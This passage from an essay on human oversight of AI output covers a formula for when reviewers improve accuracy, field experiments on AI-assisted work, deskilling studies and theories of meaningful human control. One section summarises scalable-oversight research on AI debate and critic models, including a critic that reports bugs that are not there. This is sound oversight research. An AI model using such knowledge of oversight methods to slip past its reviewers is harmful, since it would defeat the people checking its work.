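If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of wrong outputs they correct is more than about 5.7 times the share of correct outputs they overturn. A reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of wrong outputs and overturns 10 per cent of correct ones has a ratio of 3, and lowers accuracy from 85 to 81 per cent. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent and overturns 3 per cent has a ratio of 20, and raises accuracy to about 91 per cent.

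The required ratio climbs steeply as the AI improves. In the table, the weaker and stronger reviewers keep the same rates throughout.

| AI accuracy alone | Ratio required | With the weaker reviewer | With the stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer has 19 chances to spoil a correct output for each chance to repair a wrong one. The stronger reviewer barely breaks even at 95 per cent and does harm at 99. Real reviewers' rates would probably change as the AI improved. A better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain may be harder to repair, but people may also overturn it less often. An inattentive reviewer who approves everything has an *f* and an *r* of zero, so the review is useless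 but leaves accuracy unchanged. Review does harm only when someone who can't tell right from wrong changes the AI's outputs.

The AI was 73 per cent accurate in both the hotel and bird tasks, so the required ratio was 2.7 in each. On the birds, accuracy rose to 90 per cent, so people must have repaired at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, even if they never spoiled a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, accuracy fell to 69 per cent, so people must have spoiled at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers, and more if they repaired any errors.

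The formula gives every mistake equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile if it prevents rare but very serious errors, even when it lowers average accuracy. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct output, the required ratio at 95 per cent accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9, and even the weaker reviewer is worth having.

It also assumes that the reviewer can correct a mistake. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one leaves the other, but someone who suspects a mistake in an evidence review may not know what the correct text would be. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), accordingly treats error detection as dependent on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. The framework also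 says that an organisation can divide oversight, with one person monitoring individual outputs and a specialist reviewing borderline cases.

A person who can't do the analysis may still be able to supervise it if they can refer doubtful outputs to an expert instead of changing them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and the expert is right on 90 per cent of the outputs referred to them. The reviewer refers 13 per cent of all outputs, made up of 8.5 per cent that were already right and 4.5 per cent that were wrong. The expert introduces errors into a tenth of the first group and corrects nine tenths of the second, so joint accuracy is 0.85 − 0.0085 + 0.0405, or about 0.88. The same reviewer acting alone would lower it to 0.81. An organisation would have to measure its own figures to know whether referral would help.

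### Working outside one's field

Field experiments show how well people use AI for work they don't normally do, and where they go wrong. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology firm. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) lists them as 12 web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the company's website, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. Each employee planned an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly gave some of them the firm's own AI tools. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average marks out of five.

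| Group | Plan, no AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, everyone planned about equally well, and the marketing specialists wrote about as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists did not. Their articles scored about 3.4 with or without AI, though one account gives the exact figure with AI as 3.38 and the other as 3.42. AI still cut the average writing time across all the groups from 87 minutes to 22.

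The technology specialists could produce text with the same tools as everyone else, but they seem to have had difficulty judging it. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports from interviews that they often edited the AI's draft as if it were technical documentation. They cut it below the length that suits search engines, removed what they saw as marketing spin, and deleted the lines that invite readers to take a next step. In the formula's terms, they overturned correct output. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

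Harvard Business Review, on the other hand, says that many technology specialists simply pasted the AI's suggestions into their articles. Both accounts may be true of different people, but only harmful editing would make an article worse than the AI's own draft. Neither account gives a score for unedited drafts, so we can't tell how much damage the editing did. The groups were also small. If the researchers gave AI to half of the web analysts, the expert scores with AI come from about six people, too few to establish that the marketing specialists equalled them.

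These marks come closer to measuring fit than most, because IG's executives judged whether the work suited the company. An article with no invitation to the reader might be clear and accurate but still not do what the company wanted. The technology specialists applied a standard that was sensible for a different purpose, much as the housing analyst did when he checked citations. AI closed the gap in planning, but the planning did not include deciding what the work was for. IG had already decided that it wanted an article for its website, and participants only had to settle its structure, keywords and main points.

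The trial of AI advice in Kenya tested people who knew their own situation well. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues studied 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. They randomly gave half the owners access through WhatsApp to an assistant built on GPT-4, and gave the others ordinary business-training guides. Over about two and a half months, they asked the owners about their revenues and profits.

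On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect. But owners whose businesses were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse with it, and those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. A preprint of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a gap of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation between the two effects. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could cost them money without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their circumstances.

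So the weaker owners failed at choosing among the assistant's suggestions. None of the suggestions need have been wrong, because cutting prices is good advice for some businesses. The trial is unusual in measuring a result that the participants cared about, which makes it better evidence of what a decision-maker needs than any test with an answer key. It also suggests that knowing one's own situation isn't enough. The owners knew their businesses best, but some seem not to have known which facts about a business make a price cut a mistake. The evidence on how they chose is weaker than the evidence on profits, because the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not the advice that owners followed.

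Someone with the expertise can also lose the benefit of it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task that pretests had shown to suit GPT-4. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, a task the researchers designed so that people would do well and the AI would struggle. They supplied a spreadsheet that looked complete, but put details that changed the answer in notes of interviews with company insiders.

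Consultants with AI completed more of the shoe tasks, worked faster and got better marks. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that those who scored in the lower half beforehand improved by 31 per cent, against 11 per cent for the upper half. This looks like the opposite of the Kenyan result. The likely reason is that the AI's output on the shoe tasks was good enough to use almost unchanged, so weaker consultants gained most by accepting it, while the Kenyan owners had to sort useful suggestions from harmful ones.

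On the brand case, 84.5 per cent of consultants without AI gave the correct recommendation, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with AI and 60 per cent of those who also received a short course on using it. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the course showed no sign of helping. These consultants were working in their own field, and most could do the analysis unaided. But they did not know that the AI system would miss what the interviews revealed, and they failed at checking its work.

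The brand case also shows a limit of the formula for review, which compares a reviewed output only with the AI's unreviewed output. The researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. A consultant who corrected GPT-4 even half the time would have improved on its output, but the consultants would still have done better without the AI.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues then asked other consultants and business students to mark the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness, without telling them the right answer. The markers were much like a director who receives a finished report. They gave higher marks to work done with AI, even when it reached the wrong conclusion. On a ten-point scale, wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3, and those written with it scored an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after the researchers' adjustments. Correct recommendations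 written without AI averaged 6.0. A reader who relied on coherence would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong answer written with AI to a right one written without it.

The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. A current model might well find the clue in the interview notes, and AI would then help with the brand case. But a consultant still would not know whether it would help with the next case.

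### Help from a second machine

If a person can't find a fault in an AI's work, another AI might point it out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. Its advocates hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, which would let the judge pick the right answer without being able to work it out.

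In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about long passages they had not read in full, and gave them one written argument for the correct answer and another for an incorrect one. The arguments did not make them more accurate. Later experiments let the two sides answer each other over several rounds and quote from the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters and judges who could not see the passage. The judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the cases.

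Khan and colleagues then replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as one would hope if persuasion favours the truth.

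These non-expert judges could read well enough and lacked only the text, which a debater could quote to them. The housing analyst lacks the training to see why comparing people who accept help with people who refuse it is misleading, and a quotation can't supply that training so easily. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this distinction in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), though their judges were weaker language models instead of people. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen. The results were mixed when the judge's only disadvantage was having less ability than the debaters, as in questions on mathematics or science.

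Judges may also bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people assess claims about COVID-19 after hearing either a debate between two opposing AI advisers or advice from just one. Accuracy was about 10 per cent higher with two. People whose views were already close to the scientific mainstream gained more than sceptics, who had more to learn.

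A simpler form of help is critique, in which an AI lists the faults it finds in a piece of work. McAleese and colleagues tested this on computer code at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. Critique can thus raise both quantities in the formula, because it helps a reviewer repair more errors but also gives them more reasons to overturn correct work. These reviewers could dismiss some of the false reports because they could read code, whereas someone who couldn't would have to believe all of the critic's reports or none.

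The form of the help may also matter. A ranked list of answers, like the one the committees of raters saw, shows only how the model rated them, while a debate gives people a reason to doubt each side.

### Could a critic notice a misread need?

These experiments all measured whether people found the right answer to a question the researchers had chosen. If two AI systems debated whether street outreach works, the analyst would probably get a sounder review of it. But pointing out that the director had asked because of a contract would not help either system win the debate.

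The analyst could set a different motion, such as whether this review would help the director decide something. A debater with no information about the contract could still argue that the review would suit someone preparing a lecture but be little use to someone choosing whether to keep a provider. The analyst couldn't say which side was right, but even without training in housing research, he would see that the answer depended on a fact he didn't have and could easily get. A critic's suggestions might also prompt the director, as the master list of objectives prompted the students in Bond and colleagues' study.

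A critic can also flag needs that don't exist, just as the code critic flagged bugs that didn't exist. Most of the questions that Li and colleagues' agents asked did not concern anything the user had left out, and an analyst who forwarded them all would soon annoy the director. The debaters also have no passage to quote to the judge, because much of the evidence is in the director's head. She could judge the debate far better than the analyst, if he could get a few minutes with her.

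A reviewer has a lower threshold to meet when checking the AI's judgment of need than when checking its facts. Suppose, as before, that one review in 20 contains a factual error and that three requests in ten leave out the decision they are meant to inform. The AI is then right about the facts 95 per cent of the time but right about the need only 70 per cent. Someone checking the facts therefore needs a ratio of repairs to wrongful rejections above 19, while someone checking the need requires a ratio above only 2.3.

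A supervisor who wrongly overturns 5 per cent of good work and repairs 60 per cent of bad work is 12 times as likely to repair bad work as to overturn good work. This supervisor would still lower accuracy from 95 to about 93 per cent when checking facts. But if they judged whether reviews met the director's needs, they would raise the share of useful reviews from 70 to about 85 per cent, provided there was time to write replacements. The director's deputy might plausibly be that good at judging what the director needs without being able to assess a single study in the review. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for judgments of need, and they could be much worse for people who, like the analyst, rarely speak to the director.

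## Does judgment weaken when analysis is delegated for a long time?

The director's deputy can judge what the director needs because they have worked together for years. Suppose the analyst hopes to do the deputy's job one day but lets AI write his reviews until then. He might lose skills he already has (deskilling) or fail to develop new ones, both of which Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. A study that can detect one of these losses often can't detect the other.

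To detect deskilling, researchers must test people who already have a skill, without AI, before and after a long period of using it. To detect a failure to form a skill, they must compare learners who use AI with learners who don't, because a learner can improve every month and still end up less skilled than he would have been without AI. Most experiments so far last about an hour, so they show how people begin to learn something, not what years of delegation do. They also don't measure whether people understand what a decision-maker needs, only whether they get answers right or notice what is in front of them.

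### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 procedures that 19 endoscopists in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Because these doctors were experienced, the study doesn't show whether beginners learn.

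A before-and-after comparison can't settle the cause, because other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed when AI was introduced. In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found sizeable polyps in 56 per cent of patients who came for follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 per cent of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. On those figures, a clinic's detection rate would fall by six points if 15 in every 100 patients came from the second group instead of the first, even if its doctors looked just as carefully. That would be a large shift, and researchers can adjust for patient differences they have recorded, but not for those they haven't. Without similar clinics that never introduced AI, they also can't tell what would have happened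 without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, therefore classes the Polish result as a "signal", a finding that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI in other procedures during the same period. Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor with that habit might search less thoroughly when the next procedure has no AI, but return to searching thoroughly once AI is gone altogether.

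Pedersen and colleagues studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists carried out before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Endoscopists who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial counted as inexperienced, and those who had done more counted as experienced. The researchers recorded the percentage of procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger, a measure from Norway's national registry.

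| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Their final figure of 36.3 per cent mostly reflects who did the procedures in the last phase, rather than a partly lasting gain. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start carried out few procedures in that phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, this shift in workload alone would have raised the group's figure to about 36 per cent.

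The trial found no lasting loss of skill, but it was too small to rule one out. Its confidence intervals include a fall of about five percentage points in each group, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so doctors could have got worse at spotting small ones without changing the result. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much.

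The trial is weaker evidence on whether inexperienced doctors failed to form a skill. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and they might have improved in that time without AI. The trial had no comparable group working without AI, so an unchanged result could hide a failure to learn. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed stable after AI was introduced. In that study, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved faster, while those who had been poor at it did not change.

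### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what a given piece of code does and why it fails.

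The programmers with AI scored 17 percentage points lower, averaging 50 per cent against 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on finding faults in code, the skill a person would most need to supervise an AI that writes it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. None of the programmers had any skill with Trio to lose, so this is evidence that using AI can hinder people from learning a new skill, though only over a single session.

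Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool, and the other could use none. All the students then took a short test without AI and returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

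Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those without it, who averaged 56.3 per cent. This is a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (some accounts cite 0.27). A week later they scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations, while the others averaged 50.0 per cent. Their second essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations, so they had learned something that lasted at least a week.

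For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and analysed results from 1,058. Participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions, with or without an assistant built on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got the same three final questions to answer alone. The table shows the percentage of those questions people solved and the percentage they skipped.

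| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 74 | 57 | 11 | 20 |
| 2, fractions | 77 | 71 | 7 | 10 |
| 3, reading | 89 | 76 | 1 | 8 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI would have helped weaker participants meet that cutoff. In the second experiment, they screened participants with a test before introducing the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

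A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget fractions, so this isn't deskilling through long disuse. The people with AI had practised less, and they also seem to have become less willing to try. They were neither rewarded for correct answers nor penalised for skipping, so a small loss of patience could have had a large effect. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial with a longer delay, in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

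### Asking for explanations or asking for solutions

The results may conflict because people asked the AI for different things. Among Contractor and Reyes's students who used AI, 61 per cent worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, 9 per cent had it do the work, and 27 per cent did both. The students who had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but that advantage had disappeared a week later.

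In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who mainly got answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers' screens and identified six patterns of AI use. In three, people kept thinking about the code, for example by asking for explanations, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent.

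People who ask for an explanation plausibly learn more, because they still have to do something with it. But these comparisons are weak evidence for this, since people chose how to use the AI. More motivated or capable learners may be more likely to ask for explanations, and they might have learned more anyway. The groups are also tiny. Shen and Tamkin divide 26 people among six patterns, and Contractor and Reyes's 9 per cent is probably about seven students.

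Liu and colleagues' results show how misleading such comparisons can be. Thirty-seven people in the AI group reported not using the AI, and they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had it. They can't have learned from an AI they didn't use, so they were presumably better at fractions or more determined from the start. Yet a pretest had shown no significant difference between the groups, perhaps because it consisted of three easy problems.

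Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help people get. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 secondary-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher on mathematics practice but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without AI. Students who used the same model set up to give hints scored 127 per cent higher on practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The form of the help therefore matters, though hints avoided the harm without improving exam scores. Fan also points out that the trial randomised what the software offered, not how much students thought, since a student can read hints passively.

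Withholding answers can also go too far. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which those who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those whom the AI told what to change. One possible reason is that beginners don't know how to act on a hint.

People's circumstances may also explain part of the conflict. Contractor and Reyes's students had a set period for learning, and they knew that a test was coming and that their results would affect their pay. Shen and Tamkin's programmers worked under time pressure, and Liu and colleagues' participants were not warned that they would lose the AI. Someone who expects to need the knowledge has a reason to ask for an explanation. The analyst has less reason, because nobody will test him on outreach research and the director wants her review by Friday.

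Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how much people used AI by deducting from their score when they used it. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in the right order. They solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and lost them a fraction of the point that a solved puzzle earned. People asked about twice as often when the deduction was small.

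All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 among those with expensive help and 1.32 among those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap help is significant only by a lenient standard. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, although the people who had had cheap help took longer.

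After allowing for people's initial ability, Wu and colleagues found no link between improvement and the number of requests for help. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero, and people had again chosen for themselves how long to work alone. If the finding holds up, an employer can't learn much about how AI affects its staff's skills by counting how often they use it.

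### Several years of practice

Two studies cover much longer periods, but neither was randomised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The researchers inferred this by comparing problems that AI can easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

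Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users improved less the more strongly their practice fitted this pattern. Those who fitted it one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain.

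Yao found no significant link between the pattern and slower improvement among elite programmers, meaning users who had also reached either of two leading contests that ban AI. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the university-level contest, a stronger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055). Yao attributes this to the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, letting through people who had used it to practise better and keeping out those who had used it to avoid practising. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so the pattern may partly reflect skill among the elite.

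Prior experience also seemed to matter in Autor and colleagues' (2026) three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao summarises. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better when they later worked without it than colleagues who hadn't used it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but their work was more often either good or poor. Some of them may have learned from the tool while others relied on it to do the work.

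### How a small difference at the start could decide the outcome

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, give a mathematical account of how people with the same tool could end up far apart. Their learner faces a stream of similar tasks and delegates a share *p* of them to AI. Her skill, *s*, lies between 0 and 1. It grows when she does tasks herself and gets feedback, and fades when she delegates:

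rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d·p·s]

The first term in the square brackets represents practice and is largest when her skill is low. The second represents forgetting and is largest when her skill is high, with *d* setting its strength. The factor s(1 − s) keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

If a learner always delegates the same share of her tasks, her skill settles at the same level whatever her starting skill. With *d* at 2, that level is about 0.67 if she delegates a fifth of her tasks and about 0.33 if she delegates half.

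In the full model, the share she delegates also changes, rising when the AI performs better than she does and falling when she performs better. As she delegates more, she gets less practice and her skill declines, which makes the AI look even better by comparison. She ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, *d* is again 2, and two learners both begin by delegating a third of their tasks. The learner who starts with a skill of 0.6 becomes competent, and the one who starts at 0.4 becomes dependent. The outcome also depends on how much a learner delegates at first. Of two learners who both start with a skill of 0.5, one who begins by delegating a quarter of her tasks becomes competent, and one who begins by delegating 40 per cent becomes dependent.

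A better AI makes dependence more likely, because the learner needs more skill before her own work is better than the AI's. It can also delay the drop in results that would warn her. Her results improve when she first delegates, and only later fall below what she would have achieved without AI.

Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe a general pattern and have not fitted it to real people. Its learner responds only to recent results and never practises for future benefit, as a trainee with a good supervisor might. In the main version, they also assume that the person learns nothing from the AI's work, though they report that the two outcomes remain when they relax this assumption. The junior lawyers' mixed results are what one would expect from the model, but three months is too short to show whether they were heading for different outcomes.

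### Learning what people need

An analyst learns what a director needs by talking to her, guessing what she is trying to decide, and finding out later whether his advice helped. He can still do all of this when an AI system writes the reviews. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost practice at the skill the quiz tested, whereas the analyst would lose practice at reading studies. On this view, he might get worse at research but still judge what she needs as well as before.

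The opposing argument is that doing the analysis gives him much of his contact with her. He takes her the questions that come up as he reads, and her answers teach him about the decision. He may also learn less from her reactions to a review that AI planned. If she rejects a review he planned himself, he learns that he misunderstood her, whereas if she rejects the AI's, he may decide that the AI got it wrong and reword his request. The experiments don't show which side is right, because none of them measured how well people judge what a decision-maker needs.

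Huang and Vishnoi's model suggests one way the skill could be lost. In the model, a learner delegates more when the AI's results look better than her own. The analyst can easily see that the AI reads more studies than he does, but he seldom finds out whether he understands the director better than it does. He might therefore let the AI choose the question as well as answer it, even though the results he has seen concern only its answers. This is a conjecture, and it would not hold if the director regularly told him which reviews had helped her.

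Some evidence comes from jobs and exercises that consist of dealing with people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre workers who, according to Yao's summary, still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. But they had kept talking to customers while using it, and their speed doesn't show whether they understood what a customer needed. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. AI can apparently help people practise some of the skills of finding out what someone needs, if the person does the talking.

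*AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (Dunham, 2026) describes a theory of managers' judgment that Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Review*. They argue that AI can use only recorded knowledge, while managers also rely on what they have learned from first-hand experience of people and problems. A manager under time pressure may consult a chatbot instead of brainstorming with colleagues, or ask it for a solution without talking to the people involved. Lindebaum and colleagues expect such managers to gradually lose their ability to make decisions, which they call epistemic deskilling.

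This could happen to the housing director as well as to her analyst. If she asks an AI system why the contractor keeps missing its targets instead of ringing the outreach workers, she may never hear that the night shelter turns their clients away. She would then know less about what to ask her analyst. But the journal publishes theory, so the paper is an argument about what is likely to happen, without measurements of managers before and after they started using AI.

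Lindebaum and colleagues also describe the opposite outcome, epistemic upskilling, in which managers think a problem through because they know they will have to answer for the decision. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant who reviewed the study for Dunham, points out that time pressure and accountability can occur together. The director faces both, since she must decide by Friday and the council may ask her to explain her decision.

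AI can save time, which people could use for more first-hand contact. The IG employees wrote their articles in a quarter of the time, and in a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers detected. But those results don't show what people did with the hours they saved.

Studies of students suggest that the answer depends on the setting. Contractor and Reyes's students spent as long on the task with AI as without it, but the share of that time spent writing fell by about five percentage points, and the share spent reading and searching rose by about four. On the mathematics platform, students spent less time on the problems. Contractor and Reyes had set aside a period for learning and told students that a test would follow, which may be why the time saved on writing went into reading. Analysts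 have no such period for learning when their employer responds to AI by asking for four times as many reviews.

The analyst always had two minutes to ask the director what the review was for. Extra time would help him more with things that take hours, such as going out for a night with the outreach workers. Contact with the director also takes her time, and AI may not have freed any of it. If he finishes four reviews in the time one used to take, he could learn from her reactions four times as often, but only if she reads the reviews and tells him whether they helped her decide.

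## When is human control meaningful, and do organisations achieve it?

The analyst could have rejected, rewritten or withheld the AI's review, but he approved it, and it did not help the director. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what a person needs for meaningful control besides the authority to say no, and several groups of researchers have studied how officials and managers use that authority.

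### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments over weapons that select their own targets. Some critics wanted a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action responds to reasons, and that the person accepts the process as her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended these requirements to systems of people and machines, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

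A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons for acting. To apply the condition, one asks what the system would have done if those reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, seemingly without fail. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

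The housing review fails in a similar way, because the process responded to the wording of the director's request but not to the reason for it. A director preparing a lecture could have sent the same request and received the same review.

The result depends on whose reasons count. The review responded to the analyst's reasons, since he wanted a fair summary of research on outreach and got one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to humans, who may be designers or legislators as well as users, and they accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. Before applying the condition here, someone has to decide whether the reasons of the director and of the people sleeping rough count. Meaningful control also does not guarantee a good outcome, since a commander can have it while knowingly using an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack.

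The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped to design the system or who uses it to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the housing case, the supplier's engineers know how closely the AI system follows the wording of a request but have never heard of the contract. The director expects the council to hold her responsible for the contract, but she may not know that an AI system wrote the review.

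### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for an individual overseer to succeed in reducing risk. She has causal power if she can change the system or its effects, which she could not do with a broken stop button. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She has self-control if she can decide on an action and carry it out, which may be impossible if she is exhausted or her job is so dull that her mind wanders. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and other stakeholders.

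The analyst had the power to reject the review, enough time to do so and a sincere wish to do good work, but he lacked epistemic access. He did not know about the contract, so he could not see that the review missed what the decision-maker needed. Requiring his signature on every review before it left the office would have given him more power, but he still would not have known about the contract.

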